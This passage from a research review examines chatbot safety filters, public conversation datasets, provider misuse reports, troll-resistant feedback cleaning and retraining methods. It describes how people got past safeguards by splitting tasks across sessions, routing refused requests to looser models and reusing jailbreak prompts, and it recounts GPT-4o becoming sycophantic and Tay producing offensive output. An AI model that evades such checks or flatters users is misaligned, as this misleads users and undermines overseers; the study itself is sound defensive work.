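All of these messages had passed the filter, so the 1.1% that were inappropriate were misses. If the rates hold for all 2.76 million bot messages, the filter let through about 30,000 inappropriate ones in 15 weeks, or roughly one for every three adversarial conversations and one for every 14 standard ones. Adversarial conversations produced about 62% of the misses. The rest came up in conversations that looked ordinary, and a test that relies only on paid attackers would tend to overlook such failures.

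These estimates rest on few cases. Crowdworkers read about 6,200 bot messages for this comparison and must have found around 70 inappropriate ones, so the total could be off by a quarter. The gap between the two groups is too wide to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Xu and colleagues think most of the bad replies came from users who goaded the bot or were abusive themselves. Some users may also have turned hostile because the bot had just said something offensive, and the rates alone don't show which came first.

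### Who counts as adversarial

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if BlenderBot 3's own safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a rule they describe as "relatively arbitrary". Two flagged messages are enough in a conversation of fewer than 40 messages, and the average conversation had 23. One is enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. With a 1% cut-off, one flagged message is enough in any conversation of fewer than 100. The table shows how the results change with the cut-off.

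| Share of messages flagged | Conversations called adversarial | Inappropriate user messages (standard / adversarial) | Inappropriate bot messages (standard / adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 4.8% / 23.0% | 0.59% / 2.4% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 2.9% / 17.9% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 2.6% / 16.2% | 0.3% / 1.8% |

At every cut-off, the bot's rate is four to six times as high in adversarial conversations as in others. This ratio is much more reliable than the 30% figure, which could as easily have been 47% with a different cut-off.

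The method is also circular, because the researchers sorted users with the same classifier whose misses they were counting. It puts users who get past it without setting it off in the standard group, and users who set off false alarms while discussing a war in the adversarial group. The crowdworkers' ratings, which don't depend on the classifier, offer a partial check. Users' messages were nearly five times as likely to be inappropriate in the adversarial group, so the split does separate rough conversations from polite ones. However, about a third of all inappropriate user messages were in the standard group. The split is most likely to misplace skilled attackers who avoid alarming words, the users a developer most wants to find.

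The share of hostile users also depends on the setting. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, or Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in a small pre-launch trial that recruited users through advertisements. They also cite LIGHT, an online role-playing game in which players earned points for staying in character and mostly behaved well. An earlier result seems to conflict with this pattern. Shuster and colleagues studied conversations with users whom Meta had recruited through advertisements and found that 31% of user messages were bad. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages and slightly more than the 10.3% after the launch. The two papers may describe different samples, but the difference is a reason not to attribute all of the hostility to press coverage.

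### Public collections of conversations

Within two years, university researchers were collecting conversations with much stronger models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected on a free website where visitors could try 25 models and compare their answers. The researchers left the unsafe conversations in so that others could study them. OpenAI's moderation tool, a safety classifier that outside developers can use, flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the million conversations, or about 5%.

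Zheng and colleagues counted an attempted jailbreak when the tool flagged a user's message, and a success when it flagged the model's reply. For Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training, they counted 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes. GPT-4 had 368 attempts and 109 successes, and Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model with heavy safety training, had 831 attempts and 53 successes. The ranking is plausible, but this definition, like the automatic rule Creo and colleagues used, can count a request for an erotic story as a jailbreak. The tool also missed many toxic messages. Zheng and colleagues built a test mostly from toxic messages that one version of the tool had failed to flag, and the next version scored only 36 out of 100 on F1, compared with 71 for GPT-4 used as a classifier.

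For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published, and collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They ran two classifiers, OpenAI's tool and a public one called Detoxify. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Detoxify flagged 62% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, and OpenAI's tool flagged 46% of those that Detoxify flagged. The researchers read messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier missed a lot on its own. Nearly nine in ten of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, which makes WildChat a poor guide to how people seek help with weapons or cyberattacks.

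WildChat also shows how jailbreaks spread. Many users pasted in prompts they had found online, and the seven most common turned up almost 10,000 times. The most popular prompt, tried by 531 users, drew a flagged reply 16% of the time, while another, tried by only 45, did so 71% of the time. OpenAI may have trained its models to resist the more popular prompt. A long-running record can also reveal the effect of an update. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged the chatbot's messages more often than the users', but the chatbot's rate fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models at the end of June. The users may have changed too, but that alone would not easily explain a sudden drop right after the update.

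Both collections attracted atypical users. Visitors in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying models out, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that they tended to open with adversarial and explicit prompts. WildChat required no account, which *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests may have drawn people with sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that some WildChat users may have been unable to afford ChatGPT or may have lived in countries that ban it.

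Researchers have tried to avoid these biases in newer collections. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude from links that users had made public. They argue that people behave better when they know researchers are watching. The table compares their collection with three others, including ShareGPT, an earlier set of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online.

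| Collection | How the conversations became available | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users posted them | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | Users made links public | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors compared models on a free site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users got free access in return for consent | 6.05% |

The highest rate comes from WildChat, whose users had all agreed to have their conversations published, so being watched can't have restrained them much. People who share a link choose which conversations to show, but the rates in the two collections of shared conversations still differ by a factor of 18, so how researchers find and clean the data must also matter a great deal. The comparison is partly unreliable because Zhao and colleagues tested only 1,000 examples from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* and OpenAI may have changed its tool before Yan and colleagues used it.

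For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid 300 people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. This produced 138,000 conversations going back to December 2022, about 460 per person. Most of them took place before the study was planned, though people with something to hide could decline to take part. *EduWild* (2026) is a much smaller collection of 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers had built. Its analysis of failures covers only the 900 conversations with the intended users, because the teachers and their colleagues were mostly testing the chatbots.

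The public version of WildChat, the largest collection, has also become less useful for studying filters. The full dataset has grown to about 4.8 million conversations, but according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), its creators remove toxic ones before publication and release about 3.2 million. The removed conversations would include most of the visible failures.

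### Providers' reports on misuse

Commercial providers hold far more conversations than any public collection, but they publish only totals and selected cases. Zheng and colleagues note that competition gives them a reason to keep the data private. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). Part of the increase may come from a change in which bans were counted. Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy on the earlier page, but on the later one it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. It doesn't break the total down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of these users had tried to get something harmful.

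About 52,000 banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. This rate is a poor measure of how many bans were mistaken, because Anthropic decides the appeals itself and more than 96% of banned users did not appeal.

The case studies are more informative about how bypasses work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Someone in Iran used Claude to build software for spying on other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user broke the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. A group developing guided rockets in northern Yemen also split up its work and hid what the software was for. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. After a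 test launch that seems to have failed, members of the group returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

Other cases show that users can continue their work after a filter blocks a request. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically passed refused requests to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. In a case involving bird flu, the classifiers kept a researcher from using the most capable models, and the researcher worked with weaker ones for several weeks. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave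 only limited help.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. The refusal counts as a success for the filter, but it may have prevented very little.

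Outsiders can check parts of these accounts. OpenAI found public posts that matched some of the tactics in the progress reports, and Microsoft published its own description of a hotel wifi attack that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies. Much of the other information comes only from the company or the offenders. The evidence that a romance scam was taking in thousands of dollars a day comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI says it can't verify. Intent is often unclear too. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 biology research efforts over 30 days that might be cause for concern, but couldn't tell which of the researchers, if any, meant harm. Anthropic also withheld the scientists' and institutions' names, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents anyone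 else from investigating.

The reports can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A separate Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose those accounts because it had enough detail to analyse them. The reports also can't show how much a filter misses, because a company can only describe the misuse it found. The 35 research efforts could be nearly all there were or a small fraction. Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective", but testing that claim would require knowing how many harmful requests got through unnoticed, which even Anthropic can't fully know.

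The same problem affects claims of improvement. Anthropic used its findings to build new classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and updated others after studying the 832 accounts. If the next report contains fewer weapons cases, the new classifiers may have worked, or offenders may have become better at avoiding detection.

### Consent and privacy

The public collections handled consent differently. BlenderBot 3's users had to accept the terms but could opt out of sharing their conversations by unticking a box. Visitors to the site behind *LMSYS-Chat-1M* gave consent by accepting its terms of use. WildChat's users had to confirm a separate agreement before the chat opened. The people whose conversations are in *ShareChat* had made their links public but hadn't agreed to join a study, so Yan and colleagues relied on ethics board approval and software that removes personal details.

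Software that removes personal information misses a lot of it. Zhao and colleagues used such software on WildChat, and other researchers later found personal information it had missed and alerted Zhao's team so that they could delete it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the conversations still often contain private or identifying details. Its researchers could also connect conversations that probably came from the same person using several internet addresses. Some users have since asked WildChat's creators to remove them. To respect such requests, the paper's own data works only with the official WildChat release, which no longer includes those users.

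Even careful rewriting may not be enough to hide a user's identity. *RealCompanion* (2026) publishes conversations between ten people and a companion app, with the participants' explicit consent. It replaces all names and rewrites what the participants said, but cautions that "removing identifiers does not remove authorship". A person's habits of speech and the facts of their life can identify them. The only ethics committee that approved the release belonged to the company that operates the app.

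Yan and colleagues say that companies typically keep training their commercial chatbots on conversation logs and user feedback. Anthropic's investigators use what they find in conversations flagged by safety filters to improve classifiers, and they sometimes share it with governments and other companies. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic also sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

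Investigations of this kind can cover a lot of harmless conversation. When Anthropic investigated a team in Russia using Claude to build attack drones, it traced nine accounts to the group and found that eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. It could hardly have known this without examining all nine. The company faces the same difficulty whenever people split a project across sessions, as the groups in Iran and Yemen did.

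## How far user reports can be trusted

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that would learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them tried to teach it abuse. Many of its worst tweets repeated what users had told it to say, but it also produced offensive replies of its own. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The BBC's *Tay* reports that the company apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

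BlenderBot 3 did not change during conversations. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain it in large batches after filtering users' feedback, but they still had to decide which feedback to believe. That depends on how often reports are right (their accuracy), while their usefulness for finding failures depends on how many of the bad replies users report (their coverage).

### Accuracy and coverage

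To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge all 2,272 BlenderBot 3 messages that users had reported as inappropriate, along with samples of the other messages.

| What the user did | Bot messages | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no feedback | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Pressed thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Reported it as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Reported it as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
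| Reported it as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Gave another reason for disliking it | 5,195 | 70.5% |

User reports help identify bad messages. Crowdworkers judged 54.2% of the messages reported as inappropriate to be bad, compared with 17.5% of the messages that received no feedback. But a developer who trusted every report would train the chatbot to avoid about 1,040 replies that most crowdworkers found acceptable.

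Malice explains only part of this disagreement. Crowdworkers rated as good 50.0% of the messages that users reported as inappropriate in adversarial conversations, and 44.0% of those reported in standard conversations. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the disputed reports came from standard conversations. The users who made those reports may have had stricter ideas about rudeness or pressed the wrong button. The crowdworkers may also have been wrong, since people often disagree about what is offensive.

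The coverage of the reports was much worse than their accuracy. The estimate starts from the 1.1% of the bot's messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate:

- 1.1% of 2,762,243 bot messages is about 30,400 inappropriate messages.
- 54.2% of 2,272 reports is about 1,230 reports that could be correct.
- 1,230 divided by 30,400 is about 4%.

So users reported at most about 4% of inappropriate messages. The true share is probably lower, because crowdworkers may have rated some of the 1,230 messages bad for being dull or confused, not inappropriate. The 1.1% could be off by a quarter, which alone puts the upper limit between 3% and 5%. The paper also gives a report rate of 0.1007%, which would mean about 2,780 reports instead of 2,272 and an upper limit of 5%. Some users may also have chosen another reason when they disliked an offensive message. If 1.1% of the messages disliked for other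 reasons were inappropriate, that would add about 590 and bring the upper limit to 6%. Even with these corrections, users left nearly all of the filter's misses unreported.

Only about half of the reports were correct, even though users reported up to 4% of the inappropriate messages and only about 0.04% of the others. This happened because there were far more of the others. For the same reason, when unsafe messages are rare, most of the messages that an accurate filter blocks are harmless.

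Users report only a small share of inappropriate replies, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how safe a chatbot is. A few days after the launch, Meta announced that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate. The crowdworkers later put the rate of inappropriate replies ten times higher. The number of reports would also rise if users became more willing to press the button, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

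### Complaints about refusals, and praise for bypasses

Many users give feedback without pressing a button, by complaining about a reply or correcting it in their next message. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 such follow-up messages from WildChat. The model classified 82% as having no explicit feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

Some users complained about correct refusals. Such complaints are a particular danger for safety training, because the users who most want a forbidden answer have the strongest reason to complain. Peng and colleagues measured the effect on a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to predict whether a reply is good or bad. They found and corrected about 572 unjustified complaints about refusals, or 0.3% of the roughly 186,000 pieces of feedback in the training data.

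They then gave the reward model pairs of replies to sensitive requests and counted how often it scored the refusal above the answer. It did so 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them, so a tiny share of the feedback had taught the model to prefer answering dangerous requests. However, on harmless requests, where the helpful reply should score higher, the corrected model preferred it only 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the uncorrected model. Developers therefore risk making a chatbot that refuses too much if they ignore complaints about refusals, and one that refuses too little if they believe all of them.

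Users also praise replies that the chatbot should never have given. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared user messages that led to praise with randomly chosen ones from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* and WildChat. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users congratulating the chatbot for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Refusals made up fewer than 3% of replies and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among the rest. Most complaints are therefore about ordinary bad answers, though Peng and colleagues' result is a reason to worry about the few that are not.

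Such feedback can still be very useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked language models to revise replies that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. On 1,000 real cases, the larger of two models fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. An automatic judge scored these revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human readers on the real cases (0.24 out of a possible 1). On cases where the researchers had planted the error, agreement was 0.81, and seeing the complaint also helped.

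Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded more than half of the feedback, because a model judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may fairly complain that it isn't vegan, but another person asking for one may want meat. Reports of offensive messages raise the same problem, because a joke that one user finds cruel may be what another asked for.

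### Separating trolls from helpers

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix to measure how much damage false feedback does and how much of it a developer can remove. They call a user who gives feedback in good faith a helper, and one who gives false or malicious feedback a troll.

Each run used 200 messages from the data that Dinan and colleagues had collected in 2019. The researchers divided the messages among simulated users, with about ten each. Helpers labelled every message correctly as safe or unsafe. Half of the data came from helpers and half from one of six kinds of troll:

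- The standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.
- The master troll does the same, but with difficult messages, such as insults that contain no swearing.
- The lazy troll labels 80% of messages at random.
- The safe troll marks everything safe.
- The unsafe troll marks everything unsafe.
- The gaslight troll submits only difficult unsafe messages and marks them all safe.

Ju and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled messages. They averaged the error rates for safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would score 50%. The classifier's error rate was 4% when helpers supplied all the training data and 31% when standard trolls supplied half of it.

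To find false labels, the researchers split the training data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on all the others. A label that differs from the prediction may be false.

Removal by example drops suspicious labels individually. This is risky when the aim is to improve a filter, because a user who correctly reports a miss is disagreeing with a classifier. If the new classifier misses the same things as the old one, removal by example discards the reports the developer needs. Removal by user drops every label from a person whose labels differ from the predictions too often. It can keep a surprising report from a reliable user, but it also loses the correct labels that a troll sometimes gives. A combined method drops all labels from the worst users, then drops the suspicious labels from everyone else.

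Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scores each label using both the label itself and the user's record:

score(*x*) = α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*(the user's other reports).

In this formula, *f* measures how believable the label is:

*f* = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*),

where *y* is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if they marked it safe, and *p* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. So *f* is simply the probability that the classifier gives to the user's own label. The function *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other reports, and α sets how much weight the label gets compared with the record. The method drops any label whose score falls below a threshold.

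Suppose a user marks a message unsafe, but the classifier gives it a 10% probability of being unsafe, so *f* = 0.1. Let α be 0.5 and the threshold 0.4. If the user's other reports average 0.3, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the method drops the label. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the method keeps the label, since a reliable user may have caught something the classifier missed. A poor record can also sink a plausible label. If *f* is 0.6 but the user's other reports average 0.1, the score is 0.35, and the method drops the label.

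When α = 1, the record has no effect and the formula is equivalent to removal by example. The paper says this happens when α = 0. That contradicts its formula but would fit the description by Shuster and colleagues, in which α multiplies the user's other scores.

The table shows the classifier's error rate for each type of troll. Perfect removal means the researchers, who knew which labels were false, removed exactly those.

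| Who supplied half the data | No removal | Removal by example | Removal by user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers (no trolls) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
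| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method does best against standard trolls, cutting the error rate from 31% to 12%, but it discards many correct labels. It found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. With 80 false labels among 200, this means removing about 123 labels, 57 of them correct. Of the 77 or so left, about 14 would be false, so the share of false labels would fall from 40% to 18%. This loss of data matters less to a developer with millions of reports than to one with 2,272, who may be left with too few.

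Every method made things worse against gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages and mark them safe. The methods look for labels that a classifier disagrees with. But only these trolls submit difficult unsafe messages, so the training data has no correctly labelled examples of them, and the classifier learns that such messages are safe. The helpers' unsafe labels can then look like mistakes. There are probably only about ten of these labels in each run, since only a tenth of the messages in the original data were unsafe. In this setting, removal by example found just 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct.

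That explanation doesn't fully account for why removal by user raised the error rate from 21% to 38%. The method removed 63% of the false labels and no correct ones, so the classifier got worse even though its training data was cleaner. Ju and colleagues suggest only that the one-sided labels and difficult messages may be the cause. Another possible reason is that the researchers tuned each method on 24 further messages, and the trolls had probably labelled about half of those too. A classifier that calls difficult unsafe messages safe would do well on such a set, so the tuning may have favoured settings that produce this error.

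Gaslight trolls matter because they are quite realistic. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an abusive or dangerous reply does much the same thing, as did the people Liu and colleagues saw praising the chatbot for giving in to them.

The benchmark is also easier than real use in some ways. It has about ten labels per user, while BlenderBot 3 conversations with any ratings averaged between two and three. Some people had several conversations, but many would have left too few ratings for *g* to mean much. A real troll could also build up a good record before sending false reports, but none of the simulated trolls does this.

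Ju and colleagues tested the soft score on real data, 527 messages that users had sent to BlenderBot 3. It identified the messages that crowdworkers considered bad more accurately than a classifier that looked at each message alone, which supports the idea that the same people repeatedly behave badly. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test measured how well the method finds bad messages, not false reports. Meta still chose removal by user to clean the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before training on them.

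### Trolls who agree with one another

All these methods assume that most feedback is honest enough for a classifier to learn from. A coordinated group could outnumber the helpers, which Microsoft believed had happened with Tay. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) responds to Ju and colleagues with a method that can work even when most users are trolls, provided the trolls are consistent. Once you know that someone always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly, you can reverse their answers and learn as much as you would from a reliable helper.

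Ilagan has several users label each message and compares their answers without reading the messages at all. A statistical technique called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user marks the messages in each group safe. In one of his illustrations, 70% of messages are safe. User 1 marks 91% of the safe messages safe and 86% of the unsafe ones unsafe. User 2 is a troll who marks 35% of the safe messages safe and 73% of the unsafe ones safe. If User 1 marks a message unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe is

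(0.3 × 0.86) / (0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.09) ≈ 80%.

If User 2 then marks the same message safe, the probability that it is unsafe rises to about 90%, because this user is more likely to mark a message safe when it is unsafe.

The comparisons can't show which group is the safe one, since helpers and trolls would produce the same pattern with the two groups swapped. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe. This is reasonable for a chatbot's replies in general, but it would fail for a set of only reported messages. Crowdworkers rated as bad more than half of the BlenderBot 3 messages that users had reported as inappropriate, so a developer would have to add many unreported messages for the assumption to hold.

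Ilagan's simulations tested a method for recovering correct labels when some users are trolls. Five out of 50 users labelled each of 200 messages. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy, while a simple majority vote would be right only about 2% of the time. When the trolls answered at random instead, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. A troll who labels 95% of messages at random and the rest correctly is right 52.5% of the time, so their labels give almost no information about the correct ones.

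Having users label randomly chosen messages also stops gaslight trolls from choosing what to label, which is their main means of attack. But each simulated user had to label 20 messages, about five times as many as Ilagan estimates the earlier method would have needed, and in practice those messages would come from other people's private conversations. Ilagan used simulated users and didn't run the two methods side by side, so it is unclear which would do better on a real website.

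Even one determined person may be able to do harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on small models that a single ordinary user's votes can lastingly change how a model trained on feedback answers everyone.

### Honest feedback that misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, even though nobody had attacked the system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

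OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

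The ratings' contribution is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Measuring the ratings' effect would require a comparison that removes only the ratings, and OpenAI has not published one.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. If a model has learned to win approval, a test that measures approval will make it look better. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It finished the release on 25 April, decided within two days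 that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Troll detection would not have helped, because it looks for users whose labels differ from what the rest of the data predicts, and here a great many sincere users favoured flattering answers. A user who marked one down would have looked suspicious. The fault was that the buttons record only whether a person likes an answer at that moment. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when users' ratings look good.

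The same weakness affects reports about safety. A person in distress may welcome a reply that agrees with their worst fears, and someone seeking forbidden instructions will be pleased to get them. The user's approval is no evidence that such replies were acceptable, so developers have to find these failures without relying on user reports.

### Stricter filters for repeat offenders

The more sensitive filter that Anthropic may apply to repeat offenders also relies on a user's record. The company lifts it after a period with few or no violations. Much as with the soft score, the reasoning is that a doubtful message is more likely to be harmful if it comes from someone with a bad record.

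The share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends heavily on how often its users send unsafe messages. At the stricter setting in the earlier example, where one message in a thousand was unsafe, only about 2% of blocks were correct. By the same formula, about 69% would be correct for a group of users whose messages are unsafe one time in ten. That setting can be reasonable for such a group even if it would be intolerable for the general public.

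This works only if the record is accurate, and a record made by the filter includes the filter's mistakes. At the middle setting, the user in the earlier example, who sends 20 harmless messages a day, would collect about six false flags in a month. If the provider counts these as violations, the user moves to the stricter setting, where the same 20 messages produce about one false flag a day. The extra flags then make it harder to go long enough without a flag to have the restriction lifted. A novelist who writes about murder or a student of infectious disease will be falsely flagged much more often than someone asking for recipes.

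A provider can break this circle by having a person review flagged messages before they count as violations, or by judging the record with the ordinary filter instead of the stricter one. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters make mistakes in both directions and asks users to report them, but it does not say how many violations lead to the stricter setting or how it checks them. A deliberate offender can open a new account with a clean record, as the user behind the chikungunya request tried to do, so the people most likely to stay under a stricter filter are those who keep using their own accounts.

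## Retraining on failures that users found

Xu and colleagues (2023) trained BlenderBot 3x on people's public conversations with BlenderBot 3, aiming to make the new version both safer and better at conversation. When they added every user message to the training data of a small test version, its replies got worse. Adding every bot message helped only slightly, because the bad messages went in with the good ones. The researchers needed a label for each message before they could learn much from it.

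### Labelling the messages

Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to label the rest as good or bad. They had 94,428 ratings from users and 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, who had judged messages from both sides of the conversation. They tested the reward model on messages that three crowdworkers had all labeled the same way. The right-hand column shows the model's accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones in an older public dataset.

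| Labels used for training | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, cleaned | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and cleaned ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and older safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Removing all the ratings of users who looked like trolls added 1.3 points, but labels from paid crowdworkers added far more. In a separate test, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave 82.5% accuracy, better than the roughly 79,000 user ratings in the training set. With about 7,700 crowdworker labels, adding the users' ratings no longer made a difference (87.1% without them and 87.0% with them). The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers because they also supplied the correct answers for the test, so a user who disliked a reply for a reason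 that three crowdworkers didn't share was counted as wrong.

For most of their later experiments, the researchers used a reward model trained on all the data in the last row. It was slightly worse at judging general quality but much better at recognising unsafe messages, which are too rare in ordinary ratings for a model to learn much about them.

### Rewarding good replies and penalising bad ones

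Training normally teaches a language model to imitate example text by raising the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. This works for good replies, but a bad reply is an example of what the model should avoid. Xu and colleagues handled bad replies with a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

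For each token in a bad reply, the method looks at the scores that the model currently gives to every possible next token. It sets the bad token aside, takes a few of the highest-scoring alternatives and picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. The loss for that token is

log(1 + exp(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺)),

where *s*⁻ is the score of the bad token and *s*⁺ the score of the alternative. If the bad token scores 4 and the alternative 3, the loss is about 1.31, and training lowers one score and raises the other. Once the scores are 1 and 3, the loss is only 0.13 and there is little pressure left to change them. The full training objective adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual one for good replies.

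The Cringe loss trains the model to produce an alternative token in place of a bad one. An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the bad token's probability relative to every other token, which can make other unsuitable tokens more likely. However, the Cringe loss gets its alternatives from the model itself, so the model must already be good enough to produce reasonable ones.

After one round of training, the model writes new replies to the same prompts, a classifier labels them, and training starts again with the new examples included. In Adolphs and colleagues' safety test, which used abusive comments from Wikipedia as prompts, a classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, one round with the Cringe loss to 94.5%, and repeated rounds to 99.9%. The last figure makes the method look better than it is, because the classifier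 that scored the replies had also labelled the model's training examples. Scores from a separate tool also improved greatly. Adolphs and colleagues assumed that all the labels came from people acting in good faith.

Xu and colleagues tried several ways of using the deployment records to improve a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main chatbot has 175 billion. They measured the share of replies that the reward model classified as good and how closely the replies matched ones written by lab members.

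| Data added to training | Replies rated good by the reward model | Word overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Only the bot's messages that users had rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| The bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
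| The bot's good messages, labelled by the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Its good and bad messages, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
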